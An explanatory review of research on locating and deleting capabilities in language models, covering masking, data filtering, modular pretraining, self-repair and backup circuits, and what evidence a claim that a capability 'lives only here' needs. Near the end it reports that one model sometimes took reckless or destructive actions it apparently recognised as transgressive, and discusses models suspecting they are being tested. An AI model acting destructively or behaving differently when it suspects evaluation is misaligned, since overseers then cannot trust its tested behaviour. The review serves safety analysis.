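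To measure how much knowledge still leaks into the rest of the network, they trained smaller models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. Leakage is the amount of Spanish text an ordinary model would need to become as good at Spanish as the masked model, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish text the masked model saw. In one run, the masked model saw 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish and became as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7%. By this measure, a filter that misses the same text has a leakage of 100%.

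In a model with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Leakage was lower in larger models, which is encouraging, but the models tested had only 8 million to 64 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model.

### What masking costs compared with filtering

The researchers compared masking to two filters on Wikipedia. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to match each resulting model on each kind of article. For example, 99% for biology means that an ordinary model would be as good at biology after 1% of the computation.

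| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge, though both filters also left little. It kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter but considerably less than the weak one. On general topics, masking wasted about 5% of the computation (elsewhere the paper gives 6%), while both filters did better because they spent the time saved on other articles. For any given level of other knowledge, however, masking left less biology knowledge. In the Spanish experiments, it also removed more than filtering in most conditions, unless the filter caught every Spanish story.

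The masked model was slow to relearn biology when it was later trained on it. To catch up with an ordinary model, it needed about seven times as much of this training as a model that had learned biology normally and then gone through RMU. It needed about as much as the filtered models, which is roughly the best result possible, since those were never trained on the biology articles. But when the researchers started from models with equal general knowledge, the masked model at first regained biology faster than the weakly filtered one, apparently because some of the knowledge had been removed only shallowly.

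In principle, one training run could produce two models, one with biology for vetted users and one without it for everyone else. But the masked model was bad at biology even before the researchers deleted anything, with a figure of 85% on the same scale. They then loosened the partition by reserving more neurons and letting biology articles also change the embeddings and the MLP output matrices. This lowered the figure to 30%, an improvement, but after removal it was 88% instead of 99%, so more biology knowledge remained. A model seems to learn a subject better when it can use weights that also serve other subjects, but this sharing also makes the subject harder to delete.

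The researchers measured how well small models predicted text but did not test whether the models could help with anything dangerous. Biology made up 3.7% of the training tokens, which is probably far more than the share of hazardous material in a real training set. No removal method stops a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt.

### From planted knowledge to ordinary models

The masking experiments show that developers can build a location for some knowledge into a model and later delete that knowledge with moderate drawbacks. They don't show that a normally trained model has such a location, or that anyone could find it. The evidence that locations can be found after training is weaker. Guo and colleagues and Ko and colleagues found layers that worked better than the alternatives for simple facts about athletes and fictional people. The five attention heads that Bair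 and colleagues identified accounted for only part of a model's mathematical ability. The best ordinary method in LACUNA barely beat chance at locating knowledge in individual weights.

Planted knowledge is probably more localised than knowledge that a model picks up in ordinary training. The LACUNA models memorised more when training on the personal data could change every weight, and nothing in ordinary training confines such data to 5% of the weights. Real facts also appear in many documents and contexts, which may leave several copies in different places. Ko and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the patterns they found may be sharper than those in deployed models.

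The "true location" in these experiments also includes only the weights that the planted data could change. A model reciting an email address uses the rest of the network to understand the question and spell out the answer. This doesn't matter for a fictional email address, because nobody wants to remove the rest. But a dangerous capability may consist largely of knowledge that harmless tasks need too. Even the weak filter, which removed only biology articles, made the Wikipedia model somewhat worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental topics.

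Planted knowledge may in one respect be harder to find than ordinary knowledge, because LACUNA scatters a fact at random over individual weights, and nobody expects normal training to do that. The AUC scores therefore don't measure how precise these methods are on ordinary models.

Boglioni and colleagues themselves doubt that memories are always well localized in dense models, where every weight is available for every token. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data should confine it to particular weights or modules during training. Developers would then have to decide before training what they might later want to remove, and the approach doesn't help with models that are already trained.

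## What the claim "this capability lives only here" requires

A developer who deletes part of a model and tells a regulator that a dangerous capability existed only in that part is making five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The part is necessary | Removing it brings the model down to the level of one that never had the capability, and removing random parts of the same size does not |
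| The part is sufficient | The capability survives the removal of everything else in the tested region |
| Nothing elsewhere can do the job | After the removal, a search of the remaining parts finds no substitute, and asking in other ways doesn't bring the capability back |
| The part does little else | Removing it leaves other capabilities intact, including closely related ones |
| All this holds on new inputs and after further training | The results hold on quite different inputs, and restoring the capability costs about as much as teaching it to a model that never had it |

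Removing a part can cause a large drop in accuracy even if the part isn't fully necessary. Some mathematical ability remained after Bair and colleagues removed five attention heads. Sufficiency depends on the region tested, because no small part of a language model can read a question and write an answer alone.

Showing that a part of a model is necessary for a test does not show that the capability exists nowhere else, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a model stores one copy of a recipe for English questions and another for Chinese ones. Deleting the English copy stops every answer on an English test, so that copy is necessary for the test, but the model can still give the recipe in Chinese.

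Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may rebuild a removed capability by combining harmless knowledge it has kept. After losing a particular chemical synthesis route, for example, it might work the route out again from general chemistry. A search for a second copy of the route would then find nothing, even though the model could still produce it.

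Some purposes require only some of the five claims. Someone who wants to delete a capability needs the part to be necessary, with no substitute, and needs both to remain true over time. The part doesn't have to be sufficient, and it can do other things, though deleting it would damage those too. Sufficiency matters more to someone who wants to explain how the capability works or move it to another model.

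The last row's standard for lasting removal comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, which calls it the gold standard. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues nearly met it with reserved weights, because their masked model relearned biology about as slowly as the models trained on filtered data.

### A network with a dormant backup

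A network with two hidden neurons shows how a part can look solely responsible for an output without being necessary for it. In normal use, its input *x* is never negative:

*h*₁ = *x*

*h*₃ = ReLU(*x* − 2*h*₁)

output = *h*₁ + *h*₃

When *x* = 1, *h*₁ is 1, *h*₃ is 0 and the output is 1. If we remove *h*₁ by setting it to zero, *h*₃ rises to 1 and the output is still 1. To stop the output, we have to remove both neurons.

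Activation times gradient gives *h*₁ a score of 1 and *h*₃ a score of 0, so someone who trusted these scores would delete *h*₁ and expect the output to stop. Removing one neuron at a time gives both a score of 0, as does integrated gradients, the usual remedy for misleading gradients. As *h*₁ rises from 0 to 1, the output first falls and then rises by the same amount, so the average gradient is 0.

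Methods that group neurons by activity and feature dictionaries trained on normal activations both miss *h*₃ because it is zero on every normal input. Random knockouts can find it if they often remove *h*₁ and *h*₃ together. A graph of the weights includes *h*₃, and its heaviest edge joins *h*₃ to *h*₁. A method that grouped the two would have found the right neurons to delete. But such graphs usually omit the signs of the weights, so they wouldn't show that *h*₁ keeps *h*₃ switched off.

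Parameter decomposition reports that the network needs only the weights that carry *h*₁ to the output. While *h*₁ is at full strength, *h*₃ stays at zero however much of its own weights we remove. Reducing *h*₁ to half lowers the output to 0.5, so *h*₁ can't count as unimportant, even though removing it completely changes nothing. (This treats the two weights into *h*₃ as one component. If they were separate, removing only the −2 would switch *h*₃ on and raise the output to 2, so the decomposition would have to count that weight as important.)

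The decomposition correctly shows that the network uses only *h*₁ when *x* = 1. But showing what a network uses doesn't show what else is available to it. A new input can also switch *h*₃ on without anything being removed. At *x* = −1, *h*₁ is −1 and *h*₃ is 1.

Removing *h*₁ gradually reveals more than removing it all at once, because it distinguishes a dormant backup from a counterweight, a part that pushes against another part all the time. To get a counterweight, we can drop the ReLU and double the weight of *h*₁ in the output:

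*h*₂ = *x* − 2*h*₁

output = 2*h*₁ + *h*₂

These are the results for the two networks when *x* = 1:

| Strength of *h*₁ | Backup *h*₃ | Output with backup | Counterweight *h*₂ | Output with counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Complete removal has the same result in both networks. But the counterweight is already active in the intact network, so a method that examines normal activity can find it, whereas the backup does nothing until *h*₁ has lost half its strength.

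### Self-repair in language models

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer from a language model made another increase its effect, even though the model, Chinchilla 7B, had been trained without dropout. An earlier study had suggested dropout as the cause, since switching off random neurons during training encourages a network to develop backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in many later layers of several models, although it was imperfect and noisy.

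The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads contribute much of the model's preference for that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one was originally 2.57 and changed by only 0.28 when all three heads were removed, because eight backup heads made up for most of the loss.

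Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part if a researcher measures each part separately in the intact model. In their worst case, the backup's activation, gradient and ablation effect all match those of a part that does nothing. (The neuron *h*₃ is slightly easier to notice, because its gradient isn't zero.)

The researchers address this by measuring every part's ablation effect twice, before and after removing the known parts, and ranking the parts by how much the effect grows. In the toy network, removing *h*₃ has no effect while *h*₁ is present, but lowers the output from 1 to 0 once *h*₁ is gone. In GPT-2, a random backup head ranked above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best score from the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads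 that did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

To check whether other heads were compensating for the three main ones, the researchers removed the main heads and held the heads they suspected of compensating at their normal outputs. The model's preference for the right name then fell sharply.

Someone still has to identify the main parts before using the method. It can also miss two interchangeable backups, just as single ablations miss two interchangeable heads. Finding them would require removing sets of parts together, and the number of possible sets grows very quickly with the number of parts.

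In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most self-repair comes from counterweights that were active all along. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They gradually weakened and then reversed the difference in these neurons' activity between true and false statements, and measured how much other parts contributed to the verdict at each step.

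Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 responded in proportion to the change, with 52 working against the core neurons and 16 working with them. One neuron in Qwen2.5 went from lowering the score for the correct verdict by 5.7 to raising it by 8.7. Lines fitted to the results at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two strengths in between fairly well (*R*² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). The response of a dormant backup like *h*₃ would have been flat at first and then bent.

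The proportions may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The pattern also stops holding when the reversed signal is stronger than in normal use. In GPT-2, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach behaved as counterweights, so there may also be some backups of another kind.

Dormant backups and counterweights both complicate a safety claim because deleting a part has less effect than its normal contribution suggests. But counterweights are easier to find in advance. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict how strongly a part responded from how closely its input weights matched the direction that the core neurons write (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). This supports checking the weights as well as the activity, as in the toy network.

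### Looking for a second circuit

Researchers can also delete an entire circuit and search again for a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* removed the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85, ran the same search on the remaining connections, and found almost nothing in any of the four models. The researchers warn that a backup could still appear with a different objective or different data, or could need a much larger set of connections. Some of the removed circuits were also large, so the failure of the second search may partly reflect general damage to the model.

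Finding one circuit is weak evidence that it is the only one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, under controlled changes to the inputs, a search can return circuits that do the same job with different connections. A claim that no substitute exists should therefore rest on searches with several methods and datasets.

### Methods and the claims they support

Most methods for dividing a network only produce candidate parts, and further experiments have to show what those parts do. The table lists what each method contributes and its typical error.

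| Method | Necessary | Sufficient | Nothing elsewhere | Does little else | New inputs and further training | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping by weights | Only with ablation | Only with ablation | Can reveal connected backups | Only with ablation | Includes parts that are inactive in the data | Forces a shared neuron into one group |
| Grouping by activity | Only with ablation | Only with ablation | Misses dormant parts | Can exaggerate selectivity | Depends on the sample of text | Joins neurons that are active together but have separate functions |
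| Feature dictionaries | Only with ablation | Rarely tested | Miss features that the dictionary lacks | Only with ablation | Depend on the training data | A feature is missing, or a narrower one has absorbed it |
| Attribution scores with a cutoff | Estimated, often badly when parts are redundant | Testable for the chosen circuit | Miss dormant parts | Only with scores or tests on other tasks | Depend on the prompts | Cut off many small contributions |
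| Parameter decomposition | Not guaranteed | Approximately, on the data used | No, it covers what the model uses | Partly, from how often each component matters | Depends on the training data | Rarely used weights count as dead or end up in the remainder |
| Learned rotations and linear maps | Tested in small recurrent networks | Not shown by a good readout | Not tested | Tested in small recurrent networks | Not tested after further training | A flexible map creates the separation |
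| Reserving weights during training | Tested by deletion | Not tested alone | Compared with models that never saw the data | Tested, with some losses | Tested by retraining | Knowledge leaks into other weights |

No method that divides an already trained model can show by itself that the rest of the model lacks the capability. The best evidence comes from reserving weights for a subject during training, because researchers can compare the result with a model that never learned the subject. They normally have no such comparison for a finished model, since training a second one just to check would be very expensive.

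### Models with removable parts

The strongest recent claims about where a capability is located are about capabilities that researchers deliberately put in a removable part. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method that adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. Text about virology, for example, trains mainly the virology group. Anthropic writes that "the module can simply be deleted, and the capability goes with it".

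Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give evidence for the claim "this capability lives only here" in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a subject's module removed knowledge of that subject nearly as well as never training on it, and performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Restoring the knowledge by retraining was about as hard as teaching it to models trained on data that excluded the subject. One training run can produce 16 versions of the model, because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted.

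These results support four of the five claims fairly well for the models tested. They don't show that a module is sufficient, since it always works with the rest of the network, but deletion doesn't require sufficiency. Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters and found that removal worked better in larger models when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same size. But larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which is what a regulator would care about.

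Anthropic adds that the work is preliminary, that it hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model, and that the tests measure how well models predict text rather than how well they do real tasks. Most importantly, it cautions that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to do something similar with models that have already learned the hazardous material. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models:

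1. Copy the experts that hazardous text uses more often than general text does, and weaken the originals.
2. Train only the copies on hazardous text, and only the original experts on general text. The router learns from both.
3. Delete the copies, then use a light version of the unlearning method RMU to clean up what remains.

In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the added experts lowered accuracy by 48.4 percentage points on the biology part of WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, and changed the general-knowledge score by less than 3 points. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some hazardous knowledge stays in the original experts and in weights the method never trains. If the knowledge were only in the deleted experts, the cleanup step would be unnecessary.

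They also report that after further training on 250 million tokens, the biology score rose from 32.4% to only 42.8%, while it rose from 44.1% to 78.3% in a model treated with RMU. The original model scored 83.2%, and guessing would score 25%. However, in REX the added experts are attached during this training and the developer deletes them again before release, so any hazardous knowledge the model picks up can collect in the experts that are deleted. The result is useful to a developer who is still training a model, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when somebody else trains the released version.

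### Weaker claims about ordinary models

Some researchers make strong claims about ordinary models. Bair and colleagues suggest in their abstract that localization is "a general organizational principle" of transformer language models and has implications for safety. Their experiments support only a narrower claim about a few skills. They also explain that they damage performance to locate a skill, whereas unlearning aims to remove knowledge reliably. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that models aren't organised in a way that suits surgical removal.

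Anthropic uses internal evidence more cautiously in the safety documents for its released models. In June 2026, it wrote that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions and that, according to its interpretability analyses, "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". The claim is that the model represents something, not that it does so in only one place.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator examine internal readouts from test conversations and a judge score them from 1 to 10. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a score of 6 or more means the readouts connect a state, such as suspecting a test, to a concrete choice. For suspicion of being tested, 43% of the conversations scored 6 or more. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

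An intervention can provide evidence about this claim. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes tests in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and examined its behaviour. A change in behaviour would show that these representations matter, but if the behaviour stayed the same, the model might have another way to recognise tests.

In its case about misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its main claims about whole models, such as that they "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and not about where a capability is located. It lists as a limitation that such capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. None of these documents claims that a dangerous capability of an ordinarily trained model exists in only one place.

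### What partial localization can support

Finding some of the parts behind a capability is still useful. A researcher who knows which layers matter can aim an unlearning method at them, as the experiments with fictional people's faces showed, and can look for signs of the capability there. Missed parts matter less when other safeguards are in place. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that even making a capability harder to restore reduces risk, especially when the developer keeps the weights private.

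Partial evidence can also disprove a safety claim. If a developer says that a capability is gone, finding one part of the model that still produces it is enough to reject the claim, even without a complete map of the model. Showing that no such part exists takes far more evidence.

A supportable claim names the part, the intervention and the tests, and mentions any important possibility that the tests leave open. These are examples of wording for evidence of different kinds:

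| Evidence | Wording it can support | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Removing five heads from Llama 3.1 8B | "Setting these heads to zero lowered accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 40.6 points and average accuracy on four general benchmarks by 1.0 point." | "The model's mathematical ability is in these five heads." |
| Searching again after deleting a circuit | "The same search found no other compact circuit for this task. A larger backup, or one that needs a different search, may exist." | "The model has no other way to do this task." |
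| Parameter decomposition | "On the inputs tested, these components were enough to reproduce the output approximately." | "No other components can produce this output." |
| Deleting a module reserved during training | "Without the module, the model predicts virology text about as poorly as a model that never trained on our virology data, and it resists retraining about as well. We have not tested practical tasks." | "The model can't help anyone with virology." |
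| Internal readouts from test conversations | "In 43% of these conversations, a judge connected signs that the model suspected a test to a specific choice." | "We know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test." |
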